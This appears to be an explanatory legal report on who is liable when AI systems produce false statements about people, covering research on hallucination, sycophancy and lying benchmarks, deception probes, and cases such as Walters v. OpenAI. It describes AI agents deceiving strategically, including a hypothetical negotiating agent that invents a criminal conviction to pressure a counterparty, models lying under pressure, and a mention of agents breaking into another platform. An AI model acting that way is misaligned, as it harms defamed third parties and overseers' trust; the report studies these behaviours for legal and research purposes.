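# Model Error, User-Directed Fabrication and Strategic Deception in AI Liability Law

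## What are the three kinds of false output?

Liability law for false AI output determines who is responsible when an AI system produces a false statement that harms someone. Many of these systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text by predicting the next word from patterns in their training data. A language model can produce a falsehood because it made a mistake (model error), because a user told it to invent something (user-directed fabrication), or because the falsehood helped it towards a goal (strategic deception). The text may look the same in all three cases, but who should pay for the harm may differ.

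An AI model could output the false sentence "Jane Doe was convicted of embezzlement" in three ways. In the first, a recruiter uploads a court judgment and asks a chatbot for a summary, and the model confuses Doe, the bookkeeper who reported the theft, with the defendant. In the second, a former colleague with a grudge asks a chatbot for a realistic local news report of Doe's conviction and posts the result. In the third, a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, to negotiate a supply contract with the firm Doe runs with a partner. The agent's files include a background check that found no convictions, but it sends the sentence to Doe's partner because a rattled partner may accept a lower price.

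Doe suffers the same injury each time, but the means of prevention and the proof differ. With the summary, the recruiter could have prevented the injury by opening the judgment, and the companies behind the chatbot could have built a more accurate model or displayed the source passage beside the summary. Doe needs only the judgment and the summary to prove what happened. With the fake news report, the colleague could have not asked for it, while the companies could only have made the chatbot refuse, and the proof is in the chat log. In the negotiation, nobody asked for a lie. The people who trained the agent, set its goal and let it send messages unread could have prevented the injury, and Doe's proof starts with the discrepancy between the agent's files and its message.

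The botched summary is a *model error*, a false output that nobody asked for and that serves no goal of the model. Its main form is commonly called "hallucination." The news report is *user-directed fabrication*, false content that a user deliberately instructs a model to make. The negotiator's message is *strategic deception*, an output that contradicts what the model represents as true, which the model produces because misleading someone serves a goal it is pursuing.

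False output can result from either hallucination or deception, according to the survey *AI Deception* (2025), so falsity alone does not establish strategic deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, distinguishes accuracy (whether a model's beliefs match the facts) from honesty (whether its statements match its beliefs). A statement that contradicts the model's beliefs is not enough to establish strategic deception either. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to disclose the trade. A quarter of the time it trades without disclosing it, which looks like a cover-up, but the machine does not select silence for its effect on anyone. If the negotiating agent would have written the same thing about Doe with no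 price at stake, its message belongs in the same category as the botched summary.

Philosophers usually define deception more broadly than this report does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief, which is possible without saying anything false. An agent that truthfully wrote "police interviewed Jane Doe about an embezzlement", but left out that she was the witness, would deceive in this sense. The definition used here excludes this case because it covers only false output.

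In another version of the negotiation, the company that runs the negotiating service has written into the agent's standing instructions that, if talks stall, the agent should allege a conviction in the other side's management. The agent sends Doe's partner the same message, which still contradicts the background check, but this time a person chose the lie. This is *operator-directed deception*, a falsehood that the company running the system designed or instructed the model to tell. An outsider who sees only the message and the files will easily mistake it for strategic deception. Shkolnikov compares it to someone reading out a misleading script, where the listener may end up with a false belief but the strategy came from the script.

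Before attributing a deceptive strategy to a model, he wants evidence that the strategy did not come from its training data or its prompt, which is more than a liability rule needs. Under the definition used here, the goal may come from a person, and usually will, so the test is whether a person also chose the lie. An instruction like "close the deal whatever it takes" falls somewhere between choosing only the goal and choosing the lie as well, and probably no definition will classify it cleanly.

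### What "intent" means for a model

In this report, references to a model's goals and to what it represents as true describe what the system's behaviour depends on, and make no claim about consciousness. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a similar rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. The paper concedes that this rule is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and because models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

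*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent has never been a description of anyone's actual mental state. In 1954 a Virginia court enforced a man's agreement to sell his farm, although he insisted he had signed it as a joke, because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious agreement. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by imputing to them what their employees knew or intended. Gervais and Nay therefore separate the question of whether an AI system is a legal person, which they think it should not be, from the question of whether its conduct should count as intentional for a particular purpose, with a human or a company answering for it.

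Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the opposite premise in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They hold that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so courts should hold the people who build and use them to objective standards of care. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because both pairs would hold humans and companies liable, and Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could still matter to Doe. If no model can intend anything, even in the functional sense, the negotiator's lie becomes another product defect, and evidence about why the agent produced it loses much of its legal significance.

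### The people and the legal terms

The *developer* builds the model, the *operator* offers a service with it, and the *user* prompts it. One company can be both developer and operator, or several can divide the work. The person harmed is often none of these, and Doe never accepted any terms of use or saw a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) sorts the three parties' control by stage. Developers choose the training data and what the training rewards, operators choose the audience, standing instructions and safeguards, and users choose the prompt. In Hilbert's analogy, someone who makes a die with the same number on every face chooses the result, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer almost never chose a sentence about Jane Doe, but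 did choose the process that makes such sentences more or less likely.

*Fault* is the state of mind or lack of care that a claimant must prove. The lowest grade is *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. *Recklessness*, the disregard of a known risk, is more serious. In the American law of torts (civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue), a person *intends* a harm if they want it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. *Strict liability* requires no proof of fault, so even a careful defendant can be liable. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), courts usually apply it to abnormally dangerous activities and to many product liability questions.

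Doe's most obvious claim is defamation. *Defamation*, an entry in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's internet law treatise, lists what she typically needs in the United States: a false and defamatory statement about her, an unprivileged publication to a third party, and fault amounting at least to negligence. For some statements, she must also prove a specific loss.

Defamation Update's *Publication* quotes the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1931 that a defamatory writing is published as soon as anyone other than the person defamed reads it. Claimants have sued over intercepted postcards. The answer in the recruiter's chat window may therefore count as published, though it would not if Doe had typed in her own name and read it alone.

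A defamation plaintiff who is a private person must show negligence, according to the Digital Media Law Project, an online legal guide, while a public official or public figure must show *actual malice*. This means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and it doesn't require spite. The Supreme Court introduced the standard in 1964 to protect criticism of officials. The American Law Institute (ALI), whose Restatements summarise the common law for courts, is now revising its account of these rules. Its members approved a first defamation draft for the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* in 2026, and none of the draft's fourteen section titles mentions AI.

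When software produces the statement, asking who "knew" it was false raises the problem of *attribution*, the legal step that treats an act, a statement or knowledge as belonging to a particular person or company. The colleague who ordered the fake report knew that it was false. The negotiating agent had the correct information in its files, but perhaps no employee ever read them, so the two sides would dispute whether the company "knew".

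If Doe wins, she can ask for *damages*, which are money, or an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something. Damages can cover lost wages and humiliation, and according to the Digital Media Law Project, courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish the defendant. The blog post *ALI approves the "Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Remedies"* (2026) quotes a scholar who helped draft ALI's new volume on remedies as saying that injunctions are aimed at "threatened or continuing torts". Ordering the colleague to stop is simple, but an order that a model never again produce a certain sentence about Doe would be hard for the operator's engineers to carry out. That order may still matter more to her than the money, since the next recruiter can ask the model the same question.

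### Borderline cases

Suppose the recruiter had asked, "Jane Doe was convicted of embezzlement, right?" and the chatbot had agreed. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as which of two names suits a cat, and varied the phrasing. In the main wording, models agreed with the user 27 points more often when the sentence ended in "maybe?" than when it ended in "right?". Newer models in five of six families agreed less after "right?" than after a neutral question. But the same models gave way when the user stated a preference, which raised agreement by 24 points on average. None of these choices had a correct answer, so the results are weak evidence of how often phrasing leads a model to say something false.

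A leading question does not instruct the model to invent an answer, so if the recruiter believed the premise, the answer is a model error that he helped cause. Someone who knows that Doe is innocent and keeps asking until the model produces a quotable sentence has in effect commissioned a fabrication. Where the target is a public figure, Ayres and Balkin would go further and treat a prompt designed to produce defamatory material as actual malice, whether or not the material is true.

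Sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes, is harder to classify. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that it includes both cases where models are uncertain and cases where they abandon steady answers. The researchers asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions many times to see how steady their answers were, then pressed each model to accept a wrong alternative. On economics questions, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave way 7% of the time where its answers had never varied and 77% of the time where they had. Giving way out of uncertainty looks like model error, while abandoning a steady answer looks more like contradicting what the model represents as true.

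*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the mechanism behind sycophantic agreement depends on how the user pushes. When the user states an opinion, it enters the model's processing early and biases which answer the model retrieves. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", different components suppress the correct answer that the model first gave. Only the second mechanism resembles strategic deception, and suppressing an answer is not the same as suppressing it in order to mislead.

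Then there is indifference. Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, observed that a liar has to think he knows the truth, whereas the bullshitter does not care what the truth is and conceals only that. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into a measure:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to a statement being true, *y* is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. The index is near 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs or systematically reverse them, as a liar's would, and near 1 if its claims and beliefs are unrelated.

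The team also tested a small model before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying users, in a simulated shop where customers asked about product features. When the model had no information about the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. When its information was that the feature was missing or unsuitable, it made the same claim in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% after. The claims it made without information were not strategic deception, because it had nothing to contradict, but those it made against its own information come close. American defamation law partly covers such indifference to the truth, because actual malice includes reckless disregard for it, but Doe would still have to identify a person or company that showed that disregard.

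User-directed fabrication includes fiction as well as forgery. If a user asks for a comic story in which Jane Doe goes to prison for embezzlement, the story differs from a forgery as long as nobody pretends that it is true. Frankfurt makes a similar point about the bull session, in which people try out opinions and everyone understands that they may not mean them. But fiction can mislead people later if a stranger or another program copies it without its label. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives a real example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the generated summary in its search results, made a model error by presenting an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

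The recruiter may also forward the botched summary to a hiring panel. The mistake is still a model error, but forwarding it is a further publication, made by a human. Ayres and Balkin think a reasonable user should know that a language model asked for damaging material may hallucinate, and should take reasonable steps to check the result before passing it on. They allow that models may one day be reliable enough to relax that duty. Agents complicate the question of responsibility because the same system can write the message and send it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), discussing negligence in the United Kingdom, suggests that a user who tells an agent to send an email might be responsible if the email is defamatory, since writing and sending it were foreseeable steps of the task. But an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and the user will not have foreseen all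 of them.

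## Can evidence show which kind an output is?

The wording of an output seldom shows why a model produced it, so *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies an output by the best-supported explanation for it. A court would have to classify outputs in roughly the same way.

The chat log usually shows whether a user directed a fabrication. Distinguishing model error from strategic deception is harder because the log contains no instruction to lie in either case. A useful first step is to understand how models make errors when no goal is involved.

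### Why models make mistakes

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model to make it useful, often by rewarding better answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces errors to both stages.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing a statement with judging one. A model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will also write invalid ones, and they prove an approximate lower limit:

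rate of false outputs ≳ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, for example, so a model can't infer a birthday that is missing from its training text. For facts like this, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of them that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of a sample made up of items that appeared only once. If many facts appeared only once, that suggests many others never appeared at all. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

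Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in their training data. Mistakes of this type should therefore mostly affect people about whom little has been written, such as someone who appears in one local news story or none. Many of these people will be private persons, who need to prove only negligence in an American defamation case.

The recruiter's botched summary is a different type of mistake, because the correct facts were in the judgment he uploaded. In a simpler example of this type, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, counts letters reliably. So some mistakes depend on which model a company chooses for the task.

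Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training that rewards long and confident answers over accurate ones pushes models towards detailed fabrications. Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, argued in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training destroys calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

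The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. A model whose confidence in its answer is p can then expect to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This expected score is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say "I don't know". At 80% confidence it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, the 60% guess would earn 0.6 on average, so developers who train models to do well on such tests are training them to guess. Vempala (2026) was still proposing the change in a later talk with the same title, under the name "open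 rubric" evaluations.

For the law, this means that part of the error rate results from design choices. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that answered a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Few people would pay for it, but the developer decides how readily a model abstains, anywhere between that extreme and always guessing. The operator can also connect the model to a search engine, although they warn that a model trained to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing.

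A company that tells Doe "all models hallucinate" has therefore only partly answered her. She could claim negligence or *design defect*, a flaw in how a product was conceived, by arguing that a careful developer would have made its model abstain from naming criminals at 60% confidence. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, so she could also cite it to show that at least one large developer's researchers knew about the problem by September 2025. She would still have to show that the different design would have prevented this particular sentence, and the company could reply that a model that abstains more often is less useful to everyone else.

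### How researchers test for deception

Most tests start with *belief elicitation*, or asking a model about the subject of its output in neutral conditions to find out what it represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* pairs neutral questions with a "pressure prompt", where honesty would conflict with another aim. The researchers ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they treat the model as having no belief, so it cannot have lied. Otherwise a second model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. The researchers' hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time.

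In a test of 30 models on 1,500 examples, Grok 2 lied under pressure in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more.

Not all of these were lies the models chose. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, reports that 15–25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half in the disinformation category, directly ask the model to contradict its beliefs. In the largest category, the standing instructions give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. Those examples look more like user-directed fabrication or operator-directed deception. The rest apply pressure without ordering a lie, so they come closer to strategic deception, but the intent to mislead is built into the benchmark's scenarios and not tested separately. GPT-4o's 44.5% therefore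 mixes ordered and chosen lies, and an expert witness would be wrong to present it as the model's rate of strategic deception.

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Wu, Du and colleagues tried to remove the pressure altogether. They gave 16 models lists of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and asked whether one person on the list could reach another through the chain. Some chains were complete, and others lacked one link. The chains had between 3 and 80 people, with 1,000 questions for each type and length.

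One of their two measures, the "deceptive intention" score, compares a model's success on complete chains with its success on broken ones. A model that guesses at random should do equally badly on both, while one that consistently invents the missing link will do well only on complete chains. The "deceptive behavior" score is the probability that a model gets a broken chain wrong and then, in the same conversation, correctly answers a shorter question about the same gap. The researchers also asked each question in reverse to cancel any preference for "yes" or "no". Both scores generally rose as chains grew longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other.

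Nobody told the models to lie in this test, so any lies were their own, but the test may not have found any. Wu and colleagues concede that a high intention score could reflect a systematic hallucination and a high behaviour score could reflect guessing on hard questions, though they consider the two together strong evidence of deception. Shkolnikov objects that lopsided errors can come from ordinary limits of ability, and that nothing in the experiment shows a benefit from misleading the user. The objection seems right, at least for legal purposes. It is hard to see what a model would gain by persuading a stranger that Lucy Young can reach Alice White, and errors increase as a puzzle gets longer, as one would expect if the model were losing track.

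*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests situations closer to Doe's negotiation. In one of its four simulated dialogues, a model plays a seller who knows a house's true features and wants a buyer to come to a showing. The researchers measured how far the buyer's beliefs ended up from the truth. Across the dialogues, models deceived in about 26% of turns when their instructions seemed harmless, and instructions to deceive raised deceptiveness by up to 31% over the baseline. The study therefore separates deception that was ordered from deception that wasn't. But its measure depends on what the listener comes to believe, which doesn't establish that the model chose its words to produce that belief.

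### Testing for the cause

Shkolnikov's coin-flipping machine would appear deceptive in any test that examines only outputs, even though it conceals its trades only by chance. To investigate causes, he varied one circumstance at a time in two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

Chance plays a part in real models too. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it then picks one, often partly at random. Shkolnikov showed models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. He measured which answer each model favoured before the software picked one. Models that favoured the true answer still sometimes gave the false one. In the minority of cases where the software left the false answer available, about one response in five was false.

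He then used a stock-trading scenario in which an agent trades on a confidential tip, and its manager, Amy, later asks whether it had inside information. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial cannot fool her. Gemma's preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher when she did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is better evidence of strategic deception than any lie rate, because the only thing that changed was whether the lie could deceive Amy. But the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. In Gemma it was 59 points with positive phrasing and 8 points with negative phrasing.

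Another of his experiments distinguished lies the agent chose from lies it was told to tell. Some prompts gave the agent a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, while others also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding that instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Giving the agent a motive had far less effect than telling it what lie to tell, at least in these two fairly small models.

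*AI Deception*, a survey, proposes three observable signs that a false statement is strategic: it becomes more likely when it benefits the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the recipient believes and does in a way that produces the benefit. Shi and colleagues set a stricter test, under which the system must have an objective, represent that misleading the recipient would advance it, and select the output on that basis. The survey's signs would be easier to prove in court because nobody has to look inside the model, but all three matter. A sales chatbot that overstates a product because it learned from boastful advertisements will do so repeatedly, and customers will believe it. To tell whether the overstatement depends on the benefit, one would have to remove the benefit and see whether the chatbot continued.

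### What a court could ask for

These methods suggest five kinds of evidence, which would answer different questions about the sentence "Jane Doe was convicted of embezzlement".

| Evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Full prompt and standing instructions | Whether a user or an operator ordered the lie |
| Logs | Whether the agent had read the background check when it wrote the message |
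| Repeated runs | Whether the sentence was a fluke or a stable tendency |
| Changed incentives | Whether the agent still writes the sentence when it has nothing to gain |
| Tests of internal states | Whether the model represented the sentence as false as it wrote it |

The prompt and the standing instructions can settle a case by themselves, but only if they are complete. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for a fabrication. The absence of an instruction to lie doesn't establish strategic deception, because model errors also occur without one. And no prompt will show a tendency toward concealment that a model learned from its training data.

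Logs should record which documents an agent opened, which messages it sent, and which version of the model ran with which settings. In the negotiation, it matters a great deal whether the agent opened the background check or left it unopened in a folder. The company may have deleted the logs, unless a law or court order required it to keep them. Some logs also include the reasoning a model writes out before answering. A passage that weighs how a rattled partner would respond would be damaging to the operator. However, Shi and colleagues warn that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

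Running the same prompt several times helps separate guesses from settled tendencies. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. Scattered answers suggest guessing. A stable false answer is more ambiguous, since the model may have learned a falsehood or may have a reason to repeat it. More runs also make it more likely that a lie will appear. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the MASK examples when the researchers ran each pressure prompt once, and lied at least once in 63.0% when they ran each prompt ten times. Either side could keep rerunning a prompt until it got the output it wanted, so a court should fix the number of runs in advance.

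The runs also have to use the same version of the model. If the operator has replaced it since the negotiation, an expert who tests the current version is testing a different product, which may lie more or less often. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which gives the share of examples in which a model did not lie, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 95%, both in "thinking" mode.

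The most useful test for strategic deception is to change the incentives. An expert could replay the negotiation with the price already fixed, or with a partner who has already read the background check. Suppose the agent alleges a conviction in 60 of 100 runs when the price is open and in 20 of 100 when it is fixed. If 20 of the 60 allegations would have happened without the incentive, the incentive explains about 40 of them, or two-thirds. The incentive then more likely than not explains the message Doe's partner received, which is ordinarily enough in an American civil case. Lawyers use similar arithmetic in suits over toxic exposure, where nobody can be certain what caused one person's illness.

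The calculation is only as reliable as the replay it is based on. Shkolnikov's results on wording mean that two honest experts could report very different effects because they phrased their questions slightly differently. A replay run for a lawsuit is also a test, and Shi and colleagues note that models may behave differently once they detect one.

Tests of internal states usually rely on a probe, a small program that learns from labelled examples to recognise lies in the numbers a model computes while it writes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four language models with different levels of access. Access to a first layer of internal computation was crucial for detecting lies, while more data and computing power helped modestly. Deeper access did not always help with types of lie that were absent from the probes' training.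 This is a serious weakness in court, because a lie told in a supply negotiation may be unlike any of the training examples.

Even a reliable probe might not show whether a false output is a strategic lie. According to Shi and colleagues, a model can represent the correct answer internally and still give a false one merely as a side effect of training. A strategic lie should also leave traces of what the recipient believes and what the system gains by misleading them, but those traces are harder to find.

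Outsiders rarely get that much access to a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public. A judge can order a company to hand over more than it would volunteer, but companies will cite trade secrets and users' privacy.

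Experts may also agree on all the facts and still disagree about the word "deception". Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically induces false beliefs, including hallucinations. *AI Deception* excludes hallucinations unless they show its three signs, and *The MASK Benchmark* requires a statement that contradicts the model's belief. If the chatbot regularly confuses witnesses with defendants, two experts could truthfully give the court opposite answers about whether Doe's botched summary was deceptive. The lawyers should ask each expert which definition they used.

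### Asking the model why it did it

Doe's partner might instead ask the agent why it sent the message. A reply such as "I wanted to push the price down" would be a new output, which the model generates from the conversation so far and the partner's question, even though it looks like a confession.

Shkolnikov demonstrated the problem by showing models ten numbered options, telling them to choose one secretly, and having them reply only "DONE". At that point every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the models still named one, and their answers were spread across all ten. When he instead wrote a secret choice into the conversation, they assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. A model can therefore report accurately on something in its context, but it can also report a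 decision it never made. The models' explanations had the same weakness, since they gave reasons that fitted an option the software had picked at random.

There is some evidence on the other side. After GPT-4o answered each pressure prompt, the MASK researchers asked whether it had lied, in a way designed to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role. Leaving out evasive answers, its reports agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. That agreement is fairly high, but it concerns whether GPT-4o contradicted itself, not why. The benchmark also takes the model's beliefs from its own answers, so the comparison is partly between two sets of statements by the same model.

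Leading questions make a model's admissions even less reliable. Someone who has just discovered a damaging falsehood is unlikely to ask a neutral question, and a model that tends to agree with its user may well say it lied on purpose. Denials deserve no more trust, so an operator cannot clear itself by asking its agent whether it meant to deceive anyone. An admission that mentions a particular file or instruction can still be a useful lead, because Doe's lawyers can look for that item in the logs.

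## How do American courts treat a model's mistakes about people?

American courts apply ordinary defamation law to a model's false statements about people. A plaintiff must show a false statement of fact, publication, fault and usually some harm. A model's error can meet all four requirements, but each is awkward to apply because the law developed around people who chose their words, and no human wrote the model's sentence or read it before the user did.

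Falsity is usually easy to prove. A sentence counts as a statement of fact if a reasonable reader would take it as one, and companies argue that nobody should take generated text as fact because they warn users that it may be wrong. Publication is harder to prove against a chatbot company than against a newspaper, which prints the same sentence in every copy. A chatbot may show different sentences to different people, so the claimant has to find someone who saw the false one. The lack of a human author doesn't by itself rule out publication, because a company can publish a statement negligently as well as intentionally.

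Of the elements a claimant must prove, fault is the hardest to apply to a model's mistakes. In a suit against a newspaper, the lawyers ask what the reporter knew and what the editor failed to check. When a model makes a mistake, probably nobody at the company has seen the sentence, so the claimant must criticise something else, such as how the developer trained the model or how the company later handled a complaint. Harm is also hard to prove, because people seldom find out what a chatbot has told strangers about them.

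The company may also be the only possible defendant. In *Murray v. Alphabet*, a Utah man alleges that Google's AI Overviews accused him of sex crimes. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, he claims that the accusations appear only in the Overview and that Google's software composed them. If he is right, there is no earlier article whose author he could sue. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses the view that Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what other people post, does not protect AI-generated content.

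### Walters v. OpenAI

A court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* on 19 May 2025, without a trial. The plaintiff, Mark Walters, hosts a radio show about gun rights. Frederick Riehl, a journalist for AmmoLand.com, was researching a different lawsuit, brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. The foundation accused Washington State's attorney general of harassing it for its politics. Riehl already had a press release about the suit and a copy of the complaint.

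Riehl still asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. As the law firm Loeb & Loeb recounts in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he first pasted in parts of it, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. When he then gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and could not read the file. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary saying that the lawsuit accused Walters, whom it identified as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, of embezzlement. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and according to the ABA Journal he never published it.

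This was a model error, since Riehl wanted a real summary and ChatGPT guessed at a document it could not open.

Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which a judge can do when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three separate grounds: meaning, fault and damages.

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the summary that way. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its information stopped at a cutoff date, which was before the foundation sued. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly that answers might be wrong. He had seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional responses" before, and he did not believe this one. Few users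 are much like Riehl, but the extracts from the order in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, refer to "a reasonable user like Riehl".

The recruiter who uploaded the judgment about Jane Doe, for example, had no warning signs of that kind. His chatbot had the document and summarised it without mentioning any difficulty, and he knew nothing about Doe to make him suspicious. The general disclaimer is the only thing Cason relied on that would still apply to him, and her order doesn't settle whether a disclaimer alone would be enough.

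The ruling on fault applies more widely, because under it OpenAI would have won even if Riehl had believed the output. Cason measured negligence by what a reasonable publisher with the normal skill of the profession would have done, and Walters offered no evidence of what that was. OpenAI's expert testified without rebuttal that the company's efforts to prevent such errors were "industry-leading". Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply by releasing a chatbot that it knew hallucinated. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, since the developer would have to pay for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took".

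A better-prepared claimant could still succeed on this ground, because Walters lost on it for lack of evidence. The research on why models guess appeared four months after the ruling. With an expert to explain it, another claimant could argue that a careful developer would have trained ChatGPT to keep refusing to summarise a document it couldn't open, however often the user asked. A court could find that specific failure of care without making developers liable for every error. Judging care by the industry standard is also a problem. According to Eric Goldman's blog, a company as large as OpenAI essentially sets that standard and so will probably always meet it. If every developer rewards guessing, rewarding it a little less than the others isn't obviously reasonable care.

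Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights. By his own account, his show draws 1.2 million people for each 15-minute segment. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not", and he had not proved even negligence. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, says there was a lack of evidence that OpenAI "knew or recklessly disregarded the risk" of Riehl receiving false output. This wording slightly favors OpenAI. The company knew that some users would receive false output, which is why it warned them, but it did not know about this particular falsehood.

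The ruling on damages was enough to defeat Walters's claim, but it would defeat few others. He admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him and that he wasn't seeking compensation for any actual loss. American courts often presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption. Georgia law also bars punitive damages for defamation if the plaintiff never asked for a correction, and Walters had not asked for one.

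Goldman's blog concludes that a case this weak offers only limited lessons, and that seems right. The decision came from a single trial court and involved an unusually well-informed reader and a claimant with no losses. The Georgia court had refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024, which shows that early victories may not last.

### Does a disclaimer stop readers from believing the answer?

In *Keene v. Google*, readers had much less reason for doubt. James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He worked as an FBI informant in prison in exchange for a pardon, gathering evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir about it became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

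Keene alleges that between 24 May and 27 June 2025, several AI Overviews said he was serving life without parole, and one said it was for the murders of three women. The Overviews appeared in response to searches such as "Jimmy Keene net worth", and each cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false claims. Google's model seems to have confused Keene with the man he informed on, much as the recruiter's chatbot confused Doe with the defendant, but nobody has established this.

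On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court for northern Illinois, refused to dismiss Keene's claim over three of four Overviews. The fourth had stated that he "was convicted of drug trafficking". The ruling is interim, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. Durkin decided only that Keene's allegations could amount to defamation if he proves them.

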